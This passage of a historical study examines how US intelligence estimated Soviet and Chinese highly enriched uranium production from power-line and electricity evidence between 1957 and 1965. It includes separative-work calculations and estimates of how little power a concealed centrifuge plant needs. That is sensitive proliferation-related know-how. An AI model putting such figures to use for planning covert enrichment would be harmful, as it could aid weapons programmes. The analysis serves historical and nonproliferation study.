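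The photographs did not always show what a power line supplied. Near Arti, south-west of Sverdlovsk, two lines, probably at 110 kV, ran into a patch of cloud. The interpreters had limited information about a possible chemical industry there, but their maps showed nothing that needed so much power. The hidden site was unlikely to be another large diffusion plant, since the one at Verkh-Neyvinsk had seven 110 kV lines and three 220 kV lines.

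### From 1,000 MW to tonnes of uranium

Reeves's estimate of 1,000 MW for Verkh-Neyvinsk equals 8.76 billion kWh a year. At the usual 2,400 kWh per SWU, that would provide about 3.65 million SWU. With tails at 0.3%, a kilogram of 90% HEU takes about 193 SWU, so the plant would make roughly 19 tonnes a year.

A Soviet figure for the electricity used to drive the compressors gives a lower estimate. It is about 600,000 kWh per kilogram of 90% HEU, or around 3,100 kWh per SWU at 0.3% tails. At that rate, the same electricity would yield about 15 tonnes of HEU.

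The table shows how the answer moves when one assumption changes and the others stay as in the first row.

| Assumption for 1,000 MW over one year | 90% HEU |
|---|---|
| 2,400 kWh per SWU, natural uranium feed, 0.3% tails | 19 tonnes |
| 600,000 kWh per kilogram of HEU | 15 tonnes |
| A fifth of the supply unused | 15 tonnes |
| Tails at 0.2% | 16 tonnes |
| Tails at 0.36% | 20 tonnes |
| Feed already enriched to 6.5% | 79 tonnes |

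Some of the available power may have gone unused, because Soviet engineers were upgrading the diffusion equipment at Verkh-Neyvinsk between 1958 and 1962 and presumably had to shut down some of it to do so. The power lines and generating stations would have looked the same from above whether or not the equipment was running. Podvig cites reports that put the tails assay anywhere from 0.2% to 0.36%, but this range changes the estimate by only a few tonnes.

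The last row of the table is more plausible than it looks. Angarsk never enriched uranium beyond 6.5%, according to *Plant # 820*, and sent its product to other plants for further enrichment. Enriching natural uranium to 6.5% takes about three-quarters of the separative work needed to reach 90%, because the plant has to process much more material at the start. A plant that received only Angarsk's product could therefore produce about four times as much HEU as one would estimate from its own electricity use.

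An analyst who converted each plant's power use into HEU separately would have credited Angarsk with weapons material it never made and credited too little to the plants that finished the enrichment. Adding up the separative work of all the plants before converting the total to HEU avoids this error, as long as the analyst has found every plant.

Some enriched uranium also went into submarines. Podvig assumes that the fuel in the first generation of Soviet nuclear submarines averaged about 20% uranium-235, and his totals imply about 12,000 SWU for each reactor core. The first cores for all 110 reactors in that generation would have taken about 1.3 million SWU, or one year's output from the Tomsk plant at full capacity. Most of the demand from civilian power stations came after 1970. An analyst in the early 1960s could therefore assume, with little error, that nearly all Soviet enrichment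 was for weapons.

### The unknown efficiency of Soviet plants

The power figures in the May 1965 NIE came from overhead photographs and analysis of the grid. Neither showed how efficiently the plants used their power, so estimates of output remained very uncertain. Bukharin argues that estimating efficiency reliably would have required detailed knowledge of Soviet diffusion technology and plant operations, which photography and signals intelligence could not provide.

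The specific energy use of a diffusion plant depends on the quality of its barriers, the efficiency of its compressors and the pressure at which it runs the gas. A better barrier would raise output without requiring more power. Analysts could not safely use figures from Oak Ridge either, because the Soviets had designed their plants from scratch. Lowenhaupt recalled that interpreting the "totally foreign engineering" in the U-2 pictures took months.

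Even an informant inside a plant might not have known its output. Bukharin quotes a former chief engineer at the Soviet plutonium complex who recalled that only the director knew the production plans and that staff prepared the documents in single copies.

Later Russian information suggests how large the resulting error could have been. Podvig estimates that Verkh-Neyvinsk had a capacity of 0.9 million SWU a year at the end of 1957 and twice that in 1962. If capacity grew steadily, it was about 1.2 million SWU a year in the spring of 1959, when Reeves finished his estimate. That is enough for about 6 tonnes of HEU a year, not 19. At that capacity, even the 900 MW implied by the U-2 check would mean the plant used nearly 7,000 kWh per SWU, almost three times the usual figure.

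Podvig puts the Angarsk plant's capacity in 1963 at 1.3 million SWU a year. If the plant drew 1,500 MW all year, it used about 10,000 kWh per SWU. An analyst who measured that power exactly but assumed American efficiency would have overestimated the plant's output fourfold.

These comparisons may make the Soviet plants look less efficient than they were. They are hard to reconcile with the Soviet figure of 600,000 kWh per kilogram, even considering that this figure covers only the compressors. Angarsk may also have drawn less than 1,500 MW for much of the year.

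Podvig's estimates of early capacity are also uncertain. He starts from a report that the first plant at Verkh-Neyvinsk made 0.178 kg a day of uranium enriched to 75%, which corresponds to about 10,000 SWU a year. He then scales this up using Russian accounts, such as one describing the site's later output as 100 times that of the first plant in 1950, and checks the result against data on the diffusion machines. An error in the starting figure or in one of the multiples could affect all the estimates derived from it.

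His 5% margin on separative work is little evidence that the early figures are accurate, because it applies to the cumulative total up to 1987. Less than a tenth of that work was done before mid-1966, so the early figures could be wrong by half and change the total by less than 5%.

### The 1961 estimate and Podvig's reconstruction

According to *The Soviet Nuclear Program*, the United States estimated that the Soviets had made the equivalent of 76,000 kg of weapon-grade uranium-235 by mid-1961 and would have made about 285,000 kg by mid-1966. The summary doesn't give its source's title, but the dates fit the CIA's *The Soviet Atomic Energy Program*, the National Intelligence Estimate of 5 October 1961.

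Uranium supply could not narrow the estimate much, because the analysts believed the Soviets had obtained about 130,000 tonnes by the end of 1960, more than they needed to make bomb material. Making 76 tonnes of HEU takes only about 17,000 tonnes of natural uranium at 0.3% tails.

The analysts do not seem to have applied the American efficiency figure to the whole power supply. At 2,400 kWh per SWU, a 900 MW load at Verkh-Neyvinsk would have yielded about 43 tonnes between the start of 1959 and mid-1961. A 330 MW load at Tomsk would have added 24 tonnes after the U-2 flight of August 1957. That leaves only 9 tonnes for Angarsk, the expansion of Tomsk and Verkh-Neyvinsk's first nine years of production. The analysts probably assumed that Soviet plants were less efficient than American ones, that some of the power went elsewhere, or both.

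The annual HEU totals below are estimates based on Podvig's capacities and dates, since he does not give annual totals himself. They assume that capacity grew steadily between those dates and that each kilogram of HEU took 200 SWU. This is slightly more than in the earlier example because Podvig assumes that the Soviets made weapons uranium from reactor uranium that had already lost some of its uranium-235.

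| Period | American estimate | Derived from Podvig's capacities | American excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to mid-1961 | 76 tonnes | about 65 tonnes | about 17% |
| Mid-1961 to mid-1966 | 209 tonnes (forecast) | about 125 tonnes | about two-thirds |
| Up to mid-1966 | 285 tonnes (forecast) | about 190 tonnes | about 50% |

The total for mid-1961 could be from about 50 to 80 tonnes, depending on whether the Soviets installed most of the equipment early or late in each period of expansion. The American figure was therefore probably somewhat high, but it is within the range consistent with Podvig's evidence. If the agencies were counting only the uranium-235, the equivalent weight of 90% HEU would be about a tenth higher than their figure.

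The analysts came surprisingly close, given how little they knew about efficiency. They may have judged efficiency well, or several errors may have cancelled out. Doubts about Angarsk can't have made much difference, since that plant accounts for only about an eighth of the reconstructed separative work up to mid-1961.

The forecast for mid-1966 was clearly too high. Even if the Soviets installed new equipment as early as Podvig's dates plausibly allow, they would have made only about 220 tonnes by then. The agencies expected production to average 42 tonnes a year after mid-1961, but the reconstruction puts it at about 25.

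Part of this error came from the agencies' guesses about what the Soviets would build, rather than from measuring power. According to Podvig, the Tomsk plant reached full capacity in 1961 and stayed at that level until 1973. Diffusion capacity at Verkh-Neyvinsk stopped growing in 1962, and the plant later expanded with centrifuges, which used little electricity. After 1962, diffusion capacity grew only at Angarsk and Zelenogorsk.

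The power evidence available in 1961 may have encouraged a high forecast. The Urals alone had 3,500 to 4,000 MW of new generating capacity planned or under construction, and the photographic interpreters had found no new industry to use it. If the agencies assigned much of that power to enrichment, they would have expected output to rise steeply.

The forecast exceeded the reconstructed total by about 95 tonnes of HEU, enough for nearly 5,000 warheads at Podvig's figure of 20 kg each.

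## The Lanzhou plant and China's first bomb test, 1959–1965

At Lanzhou, in north-west China, American analysts had to decide whether a diffusion plant was running at all, whereas Charles Reeves had measured the power supply of a plant in the Urals that the CIA already knew was working. Electricity ought to be good evidence, because a diffusion plant can't enrich uranium without a large power supply. The analysts assessed Lanzhou's power supply correctly in 1959 and again in early 1963, but they were still surprised that China's first bomb, tested in October 1964, contained uranium from the plant.

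According to *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile* (Zhang, 2017), the Chinese delegation that went to Moscow in April 1956 to ask for nuclear help did not at first request an enrichment plant, because one would cost too much and use too much electricity. China planned to make plutonium first. The delegates changed their minds during the talks, and the Soviet side offered them diffusion machines that it had just retired. Construction of the Lanzhou plant began in 1958 beside the Yellow River.

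### No power supply in 1959

American photographs from September 1959 showed one very large building near Lanzhou, unmistakably of Soviet design. Its exterior was largely finished, but it had no power supply. *The Chinese Test* (Hughes, 1964), a memorandum from the State Department's intelligence bureau to the Secretary of State, cited the lack of electricity as the reason the plant could not have been operating then.

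That judgement was right. The Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Selections From 'China Today'* (1988), an American translation of parts of an official Chinese history, reports that the main building was completed on 18 December 1959 and the first machines were installed nine days later. Soviet specialists left in August 1960, and Chinese engineers did not finish installing the equipment until November 1962.

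A missing power supply is unusually strong evidence that a plant is idle, but only on the day of the photograph. Ample power is weaker evidence that a plant is running, since an idle plant may have it too.

In April 1962 the analysts were still unsure what the Lanzhou building was. The U.S. intelligence community's *Chinese Communist Advanced Weapons Capabilities* (1962) lists it as a suspected diffusion plant. It describes the plant as incomplete and probably unable to make weapon-grade uranium before 1965. The plant was incomplete, but the Chinese had begun testing ten of its machines a few months earlier.

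### Two transformers out of 38

New photographs from March and June 1963 gave analysts much more evidence. That July, the U.S. intelligence community's special estimate *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963) described the diffusion plant's power supply. A nearby hydroelectric station, apparently meant for the plant, still needed a lot of work. Two transmission lines ran to the plant from a thermal power station in Lanzhou, and one looked complete. The plant had a new substation, and workers had begun to install transformers beside the main building, but only two of a probable 38 were in place.

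The Federation of American Scientists' *Lanzhou Nuclear Fuel Complex* gives more of the American reasoning. The thermal station could generate 200 to 250 MW. Analysts used its apparent surplus and the estimated capacity of the substation's transformers to calculate that the diffusion plant could receive about 100 MW. The size of the building and the capacity of its cooling towers were consistent with that load. The towers did not seem to be working in March, and the analysts thought the Chinese might be testing a few stages.

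This was a good description of the plant. Zhang dates the start of the first group of machines to April 1963. If the 38 transformers shared 100 MW equally, two could carry about 5 MW, enough for a small part of the plant but far too little for full operation.

The 100 MW figure would have given a poor estimate of annual output. At the usual 2,400 kWh per SWU, it implies about 1.9 tonnes of 90% HEU a year. Zhang found no Chinese figure for the early years, but cites an American estimate from 1972 of only 150 to 330 kg a year. The plant did not reach its original design capacity, which Zhang takes to be 100,000 SWU a year, until 1975. If it drew 100 MW then, it used nearly 8,800 kWh per SWU. That is close to the figures derived earlier for Soviet plants, as one might expect of second-hand Soviet machines.

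Even at that low efficiency, 100 MW would power the separative work for one bomb in about 20 days. The power evidence therefore gave no reason to doubt that Lanzhou could supply a bomb once it was running properly.

Yet the agencies concluded in July 1963 that the plant would "probably not be able, under the most advantageous circumstances," to produce weapon-grade uranium before 1966, and they thought 1968 or 1969 more likely. They based these dates on the size of the building and the difficulty of extending and equipping it, not on the power supply.

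### Why the building looked too small

The main building measured roughly 1,900 by 150 feet. American analysts thought that it could hold about 1,800 stages and that a plant needed about 4,000 to make weapon-grade uranium. China would therefore have to build a second building of similar size. There was room for one inside the security fence, and the analysts saw some sign that work might be starting there. The earliest date of 1966 assumed that work was starting and that all the specialised equipment was promptly available.

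The number of stages matters because each stage multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by roughly the same small factor. That ratio is about 1 to 140 in natural uranium and 9 to 1 at 90% enrichment, so the plant has to multiply it by about 1,260. If 4,000 stages can do that, 1,800 stages multiply it by only about 25, which gives uranium enriched to 15%. This calculation is simplified, since some stages in a real plant extract uranium-235 from the tails, but it shows why the analysts expected Lanzhou to produce reactor fuel and not bomb material.

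The analysts' logic was sound, but they probably had the wrong number of stages. The Chinese history describes several thousand main machines of various sizes. It gives no exact count of stages, and not every machine was necessarily a separate stage, but several thousand machines are hard to reconcile with the American figure of 1,800 stages. That figure works out to about 158 square feet of floor per stage. The analysts may have allowed too much space for machines near the enriched end of the plant, which can be much smaller than the rest in a diffusion plant because so little gas flows through them.

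### Waiting for plutonium

Since Lanzhou seemed to be years from making bomb material, the analysts based their forecasts of a Chinese test on plutonium. Photographs of Baotou, in Inner Mongolia, had shown what they believed was a small air-cooled reactor of about 30 MW. They thought it could make enough plutonium for one or two crude bombs a year. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) notes that earlier nuclear powers had also begun with plutonium, and that the Baotou discovery encouraged analysts to expect the same of China.

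In September 1963 new photographs showed a diffusion plant that appeared, in Hughes's words, "complete and ready to go". Analysts again judged that it was not operating, but this time for reasons other than a lack of electricity. Hughes calls these "different but equally reasonable arguments" without explaining them. The judgement was probably wrong, at least for part of the plant, because the Chinese had started the first group of machines five months earlier.

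By August 1964 the analysts had clear evidence that a test was coming. Photographs of Lop Nor, in the western desert, showed a 325-foot tower inside a large circle, with bunkers and instrument sites under construction. In the CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964), the agencies agreed that this was a test site that could be ready in about two months. They admitted it would be "incongruous" to prepare a site without a bomb nearly ready to test.

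They nevertheless thought that the test would come after the end of the year. The supposed reactor at Baotou seemed to have started in late 1963 or early 1964, so a plutonium bomb could not be ready before mid-1965. They considered an undiscovered reactor and a foreign supplier as other possible sources of fissile material. They mentioned Lanzhou, which had by then been producing 90% HEU for seven months, only as an "incomplete" plant and an example of a project that had fallen behind.

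In September the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told an American diplomat that China could test a bomb at almost any time. Burr reports that CIA analysts still thought a test was more likely after 1964, unless China had a reactor they hadn't found. The Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, was more cautious and announced on 29 September that a test might come soon.

### Uranium in the debris

China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964. The US Air Force collected radioactive debris, and analysis showed that the bomb had used highly enriched uranium. Hughes told Rusk on 2 November that the estimates made before the test had not anticipated that China could produce this material. Most of the experts had thought that the single building at Lanzhou could not make it.

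American officials considered several explanations over the next few weeks.

| Possible source of the uranium | Objection at the time |
|---|---|
| Lanzhou alone, in batches | Too little time or space |
| Lanzhou, with electromagnetic separation as a second step | No such facility found; expensive and inefficient except for small amounts |
| Lanzhou, with gas centrifuges as a second step | No such facility found; centrifuges thought harder to develop than diffusion |
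| A second diffusion plant | Would need about 100 MW that nobody could find in the Chinese grid |
| The Soviet Union | China had publicly complained that Moscow refused it even a sample bomb |

In batch operation, a plant stores its product and later feeds it back through the same machines. On the rough figures above, 1,800 stages would enrich natural uranium to 15% on the first pass, about 80% on the second, and well past 90% on the third. Each pass takes time, and the plant has to empty and refill its stages between passes. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *An Assessment of the Chicom Ability to Produce and Deliver Nuclear Weapons* (1964) estimated that this method would yield about 20 to 100 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year. If a second facility finished the enrichment instead, the yield could reach a few hundred kilograms.

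Only the argument against a second diffusion plant relied on electricity, and it was sound. A plant like Lanzhou would have used a noticeable share of the power in most Chinese regions, and Hughes thought a second one was hard to reconcile with what Washington knew about electricity supply and consumption. China did not start building its second diffusion plant, at Heping, until 1966.

The same argument could not rule out a small diffusion plant that further enriched Lanzhou's product. Starting with uranium enriched to about 20%, such a plant would have needed only a tenth of the power, about 10 MW, which would have been easy to overlook.

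Hughes found electromagnetic separation more plausible than a second diffusion plant because an electromagnetic facility could escape detection. The agencies preferred this explanation in the CIA's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program*, completed on 10 February 1965. They thought that Lanzhou had partly enriched the uranium and that an electromagnetic facility had completed the enrichment, as one had in the early Soviet programme. They considered a Soviet or other foreign source highly unlikely.

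Analysts identified the right plant but were wrong about the enrichment process. *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* describes four electromagnetic separators at an institute in Beijing. Only one, a laboratory machine from 1962, was there before the test, and the first production-sized one followed in 1965. According to the Chinese history, Lanzhou reached 90% enrichment in its own machines, without a second process. Burr adds that China had a centrifuge programme by October 1964, but it is unclear whether this contributed any material to the test.

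### The infrared flights

The CIA had been preparing to use an airborne infrared scanner, which could show more directly whether Lanzhou was running by detecting waste heat from its machines. Ordinary photographs could not show whether the machines were drawing current.

According to the CIA's history of the U-2 programme, the agency asked the Pentagon early in 1963 to pay for such a scanner. The Pentagon refused, so the CIA itself hired Texas Instruments and disguised the devices as forest fire detectors. In September 1963 a test model revealed activity inside the American nuclear plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford. The scanner became operational on 26 October 1964, ten days after the Chinese test, and the agency then had only one.

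Pilots from Taiwan needed four attempts to scan the Lanzhou plant from a U-2. The first pilot fell ill. On 25 November 1964 the second came within ten miles of the city but turned away when an unknown missile battery fired at the aircraft. Bad weather ended the third flight in December. The fourth flight scanned the plant on 8 January 1965, and the images showed that the plant was operating.

*The U-2, OXCART, and the SR-71* (Richelson, 2002) lists a preliminary CIA report on this flight dated 8 February, two days before the agencies completed their new estimate. It is unclear how widely the result had circulated by then, but it would not have settled their argument about the second step, because a diffusion plant gives off much the same heat whether it is making reactor fuel or bomb material. The CIA's history therefore overstates the value of infrared images when it suggests they could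 show whether a plant was producing weapon-grade uranium.

The scan also came too late to show when the plant had started. A scan in September 1963 might have corrected the judgement that Lanzhou was idle, although only part of the plant was running then and the heat would have been fainter.

### An early start and a change of plan

After the test, the experts who tried to explain how Lanzhou could have made the uranium assumed that the plant had been operating for only about a year, because of the mistake in September 1963. It had begun starting up eighteen months before the test, so they allowed too little time for the work.

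They also could not have known how the Chinese had shortened the start-up. The original Soviet programme would have produced HEU too late for the test planned for 1964. Chinese theorists recalculated it so that engineers could start the machines in nine groups and draw off product once five were running, half a year earlier than planned. The fifth group started in December 1963. At 11:05 a.m. on 14 January 1964, operators opened the valves and collected the first 90% HEU. The whole plant was running by July.

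Lanzhou therefore made its first bomb material before it needed its full power supply. Anyone waiting for all the transformers to appear or the hydroelectric station to open could have missed this early production.

The supply of uranium hexafluoride gas was also limited. Zhang reports that a small pilot facility near Beijing had made only 18.5 tonnes by October 1963, and that this was the plant's first feed. The gas contained about 12.5 tonnes of uranium, enough for at most 57 kg of 90% HEU with tails at 0.3%. Some of that would have remained inside the machines. China still made the first bomb core in May 1964 and a spare soon afterwards.

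It was reasonable to expect a plutonium bomb, since China had planned in 1956 to make plutonium first. But when the Soviet specialists left in 1960, the main building at Lanzhou was finished and most of its equipment had arrived, while the plutonium reactor at Jiuquan was little more than a hole with a concrete base. The Chinese ministry in charge suspended work on the reactor and concentrated on Lanzhou. American analysts did not learn of this change, and because of a supposed reactor at Baotou, they thought China was much closer to producing plutonium than it was.

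Two days after the successful flight over Lanzhou, the CIA sent a U-2 with the infrared scanner toward Baotou. A missile brought the plane down 26 miles short of the target, and the agency never used the scanner over China again. Zhang's history of Chinese plutonium production includes no reactor at Baotou. The first production reactor, at Jiuquan, started up in October 1966, two years after the bomb test.

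## Centrifuges and the Soviet change of method that US analysts missed

When American officials tried to explain the uranium in China's first bomb, they gave little weight to gas centrifuges, which they thought harder to develop than diffusion. Yet the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American nuclear programme, had been studying since at least 1959 how a country might use centrifuges to make bomb material in secret. The Soviet Union had been running centrifuges since 1957.

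### What Washington knew by 1960

As with Verkh-Neyvinsk, American officials first learned about the Soviet centrifuge from people the Soviets had sent home. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, includes a June 1955 CIA report based on an interview with a former prisoner of war. In the late 1940s he had helped a team trying to build a centrifuge at an institute in Soviet Georgia. He had seen little progress, and he remembered a German colleague saying that nobody could expect the method ever to work on an industrial scale.

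Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer from the same project, was much more encouraging. The AEC brought him to Washington in early 1957, and he described a Soviet centrifuge that ran reliably and was far simpler than anything under development in the United States or Germany. In 1958 the AEC recruited him to reproduce it at the University of Virginia.

American officials had a good description of the laboratory machine, but Zippe could not tell them what the Soviets did with it afterwards. Bukharin writes that the Soviet authorities kept the Germans and Austrians away from weapons production and made them wait two years before going home.

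The AEC worried mainly about other countries. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) describes a February 1960 briefing by the AEC's research director to officials from the CIA, the State and Defense Departments and the White House. The director said that a plant making 500 kg of HEU a year, enough for about ten weapons, would be relatively cheap and that some 20 countries could build one.

At a congressional hearing that August, Senator Clinton Anderson asked how secret the centrifuge could be if the Russians already had it. AEC chairman John McCone thought the question was fair, but said it "isn't the Soviets we're worried about". He named Japan, Israel, Egypt and Argentina, and joked that a group of Chicago gangsters might manage it.

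In 1960 and 1961 the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to keep new centrifuge research secret. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, still stole the technology in the 1970s and later supplied it to Iran.

### A hidden plant on 3 megawatts

In *Production of Enriched Uranium for Nuclear Weapons*, the Oak Ridge engineers Levin, Hatch and Von Halle (1960) estimated what a secret centrifuge plant would need to make 50 kg of uranium-235 a year in highly enriched form, which they thought enough for at least one bomb. With a centrifuge that experiments had already shown to be workable, the plant would need about 3 MW and half an acre. With an improved machine they expected within three years, it would need about 1 MW and a quarter of an acre.

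They said the most important reason such a plant would suit secret operation was its low power requirement. Ordinary power lines could supply it, or the owners could use diesel generators on the site, leaving no power line for an analyst to trace. The building might be three or four storeys high, but it would not stand out in an industrial area. They concluded that the plant would be difficult to detect, especially in an industrial country.

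The wartime plant at Oak Ridge covered 44 acres and employed about 12,000 people at its peak, according to Kemp's article as quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*. The main building at Lanzhou covered about six and a half acres. Charles Reeves's estimate of the power supply to Verkh-Neyvinsk had a margin of error of plus or minus 150 MW, which is as much power as fifty of the 3 MW plants would have used.

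Levin and colleagues did not think every country could hide a centrifuge plant. They expected West Germany or Sweden to produce a first weapon in about five years without outside help. Brazil or Israel would have to import some equipment and would take about six and a half years. Egypt or Cuba would take about eight years and need foreign advisers and suppliers for almost everything.

They doubted that a country in Egypt's or Cuba's position could keep the whole project secret, partly because of the electricity it would use. The plant's 3 MW load would be 2 to 5% of the power used in a typical country of this kind, which implies a national average of only 60 to 150 MW. A load of that size might be worth investigating there, but nobody would have noticed it in the Urals, where 6,500 MW was available.

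Four years later, Levin, Powers and Von Halle (1964) repeated the exercise in *Nth Power Evaluation* with six centrifuges, some of them 5 to 10 years from completion. The "Nth power" was whichever country next acquired the bomb. The small plant would need 0.5 to 8.4 MW and at most three-quarters of an acre, depending on the machine. A plant for 500 kg a year would need 2.9 to 21 MW. They still thought physically concealing the small plant "should present no problems".

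They had become less optimistic about how quickly anyone could build it. According to a summary reproduced by the National Security Archive, an industrial country would need eight years, or five if it knew something of the American work.

General Electric had estimated a far lower power requirement. *Control of and Cooperation in Gas Centrifuge Research and Development Technology* (Wells, 1960), an AEC memorandum written a week before the first Oak Ridge study appeared, describes the company's hypothetical plant, which would make 500 kg of uranium-235 a year on about 1 MW. That is ten times the output of the better Oak Ridge plant for the same power.

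### Small plants came before efficient machines

The 1960 figures look like early evidence that centrifuges saved electricity, but checking this requires dividing the power by the amount of separative work.

By the Oak Ridge engineers' figures, each of their 1960 plants had a capacity of 8,640 SWU a year. The formula for separative work gives nearly the same result, about 8,630 SWU, if the 25 tons of uranium feed the engineers assumed per year were American short tons (22.7 tonnes) and the product contained 50 kg of uranium-235 at 90% enrichment. The tails would then be 0.49% uranium-235.

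A steady 3 MW is 26.3 million kWh a year, so the first plant would have used about 3,040 kWh per SWU and the second about 1,010. The study's cost tables instead assume 2,400 and 1,200 kW, which would give about 2,430 and 1,220 kWh per SWU. On either set of figures, the centrifuge available in 1960 used at least as much electricity per SWU as diffusion, which takes about 2,400 kWh. The improved machine would have used roughly half as much as diffusion.

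The proposed plant needed little power because it was small. A diffusion plant of the same capacity would have needed only 2.4 MW, but building one that small would have been impractical, because diffusion takes thousands of stages to reach weapon grade, however little uranium the plant produces. Centrifuges need far fewer stages, so a country that wanted one bomb a year could build a plant just large enough to supply it.

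The National Security Archive compares the small plant's power, which it gives as 4 MW rather than 3, with the hundreds or thousands of megawatts that diffusion plants used. Most of that difference comes from the size of the programmes rather than the process.

The table gives the specific energy use for each estimate. The values for the General Electric plant and the 1964 plants are approximate because they are based on the assumption that separative work per kilogram was the same as in the 1960 study.

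| Estimate | Uranium-235 a year | Power | kWh per SWU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge 1960, available machine | 50 kg | 3 MW | 3,040 |
| Oak Ridge 1960, improved machine | 50 kg | 1 MW | 1,010 |
| General Electric 1960 | 500 kg | 1 MW | 100 |
| Oak Ridge 1964, small plant | 50 kg | 0.5–8.4 MW | 510–8,500 |
| Oak Ridge 1964, large plant | 500 kg | 2.9–21 MW | 290–2,100 |

The highest figure, more than three times that for diffusion, may be for Zippe's original machine. The Oak Ridge engineers included the machine only for comparison and did not consider it practical even for the small plant.

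General Electric had in effect predicted the efficiency of modern centrifuges, which use 40 to 50 kWh per SWU according to the World Nuclear Association. But in 1960 this was a forecast that depended on a $6 million research programme. The 1964 study, written after three more years of American development work, still put the large plant's power at nearly three times General Electric's figure, even with the most economical machine.

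Centrifuges simpler than those in today's commercial plants fall in between. Habib's paper gives about 200 kW and 500 square metres for a plant that would do about 5,000 SWU a year, roughly enough for one bomb. That is 350 kWh per SWU, well above the 50 to 100 kWh assumed earlier for a small modern plant. A new nuclear state might therefore need 200 kW to make one bomb a year, rather than 30 to 60 kW. This is still only a fifteenth of the power of the first Oak Ridge plant, for a little over half the separative work. One diesel generator could supply it.

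### The Soviet changeover

In February 1960, Levin and colleagues wrote that there was no indication anyone had successfully run even two centrifuges connected together. By then the Soviets had been running about 2,400 for more than two years.

Podvig dates this pilot plant to 1957 and places it at Verkh-Neyvinsk, inside the building that had housed the first Soviet diffusion plant. Its capacity was about 1,500 SWU a year, so the plant would have taken three and a half years to do the separative work for one bomb. But it worked, and the Soviets decided to build a full-scale plant at the same site.

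Accounts differ on when the large plant started. Bukharin writes that its first phase was operating by 1962 and the whole plant by 1964. Podvig, citing a Russian history published in 2009, writes that it started up in three phases between 1964 and 1966. He estimates that it had some 700,000 centrifuges and a capacity of 720,000 SWU a year, enough for about 130 bombs. In June 1964 the Soviets also started centrifuges at Zelenogorsk, in a building officially called the "chemical purification plant".

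American intelligence agencies concluded in their National Intelligence Estimate of mid-1964 that "significant U-235 production by the ultracentrifuge and other methods is unlikely" (quoted in Bukharin). "Ultracentrifuge" was a common name for the gas centrifuge. The agencies cited the size of the Soviet diffusion complex as evidence.

How wrong the US agencies were depends on whose dates are right. By Bukharin's dates, a centrifuge plant with about an eighth of all Soviet enrichment capacity was already in full operation. By Podvig's, most of that plant had not yet started, so the agencies were nearly right about production at the time. But they were badly wrong about where Soviet enrichment was heading, as Podvig's estimates for Verkh-Neyvinsk show.

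| Year | Diffusion, million SWU a year | Centrifuges, million SWU a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 0.9 | 0.0015 |
| 1966 | up to 1.8 | 0.72 |
| 1971 | 1.3 | 4.9 |
| 1979 | little or none | 9.5 |
| 1993 | none | 11.9 |

By 1979 the site could do more than five times as much separative work as in 1962. Diffusion plants of that capacity would have needed about 2,600 MW. None of these accounts gives the specific energy use of the Soviet centrifuges, but they would have drawn about 380 MW at 350 kWh per SWU, or about 110 MW at 100 kWh per SWU. Both figures are less than half the roughly 900 MW that the CIA attributed to the site after the 1959 U-2 flight. Anyone who still converted power into output at the diffusion rate would have concluded that enrichment at Verkh-Neyvinsk was in steep decline.

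The Soviets took almost thirty years to retire their diffusion machines. They closed three of the older plants at Verkh-Neyvinsk in 1966 and 1967 and began dismantling the last one in 1973. Tomsk began converting to centrifuges that year, and Zelenogorsk in 1976. Angarsk came last, apparently because the area has earthquakes and engineers did not have a centrifuge that could withstand them until the late 1980s. By 1993 no diffusion machines were in service. Podvig estimates that centrifuges did about 70% of Soviet separative work up to 1988, or about 280 million of the 400 million SWU.

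### The silence about Zippe's patents

After Zippe returned to the West, he patented the kind of centrifuge he had worked on in the Soviet Union. Nikolai Sinev, the chief Soviet centrifuge designer in the 1950s, considered this plagiarism. Sinev, quoted by Bukharin, recalls that the leaders of the Soviet programme learned of the patents and decided not to react. A protest would have shown that they were working on centrifuges, and they preferred the West to think they still depended on diffusion.

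Secrecy also prevented the Soviet Union from patenting the design abroad. Another participant later complained bitterly about the economic damage and the effect on morale.

Sinev wrote that Soviet officials kept up the concealment for over 30 years, which would take it to about the end of the 1980s. Western agencies may have worked out the truth earlier, but Bukharin, whose article covers the period up to 1970, does not say when.

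The Soviet Union sold enrichment services to Western Europe while keeping its switch to centrifuges secret. Podvig puts these sales at 40 million SWU by the end of 1988. Customers did not need to know which process was used, because the enriched uranium was the same either way.

### Why the evidence pointed the wrong way

Reeves's method had worked at Verkh-Neyvinsk because the CIA already knew the plant used diffusion. Once the Soviets added centrifuges, even an exact figure for the site's power supply would have been misleading. If they had given 45 MW, or 5% of the site's 900 MW, to centrifuges that used 100 kWh per SWU, those centrifuges would have provided 3.9 million SWU a year, more than twice the site's diffusion capacity in 1962.

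The extra load would not have stood out either. The first full-scale plant would have drawn about 8 MW at 100 kWh per SWU, 29 MW at 350 kWh per SWU, or 83 MW at the rate of the improved Oak Ridge machine of 1960. All three figures are well within Reeves's 150 MW margin. The analysts also could not have recognized a mismatch between power and output, because they were so unsure how efficiently the diffusion plants used electricity.

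Photographs were little help, since the Soviets installed many of the centrifuges in old diffusion buildings, whose roofs and power lines would have looked much the same from above after the change. They also put up some new buildings. A very large one with no new power supply might have made an analyst suspicious, but it could also have been a workshop or warehouse.

Analysts had some reason to treat the diffusion complex as evidence against centrifuges. They could expect a government with a much better method to stop building the old one, and the Soviets did not finish equipping Angarsk until 1963. American cost estimates also favoured diffusion. According to Wells, the AEC calculated in 1960 that a plant using the published German centrifuge would produce uranium-235 at ten times the American price, and one using a newer German model at two to four times the American price.

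But enrichment plants take years to plan and build, so the complex of 1964 reflected decisions from the 1950s. Bukharin dates the closed city at Zelenogorsk, the newest of the four sites, to 1956, a year before the pilot centrifuge plant started. The Soviets had therefore chosen all four sites for diffusion before they had run even a pilot centrifuge plant. They also had good reason to keep the old plants running while they built new ones, because they wanted as much enriched uranium as they could get. They kept adding diffusion machines at Zelenogorsk until 1970, alongside the centrifuges.

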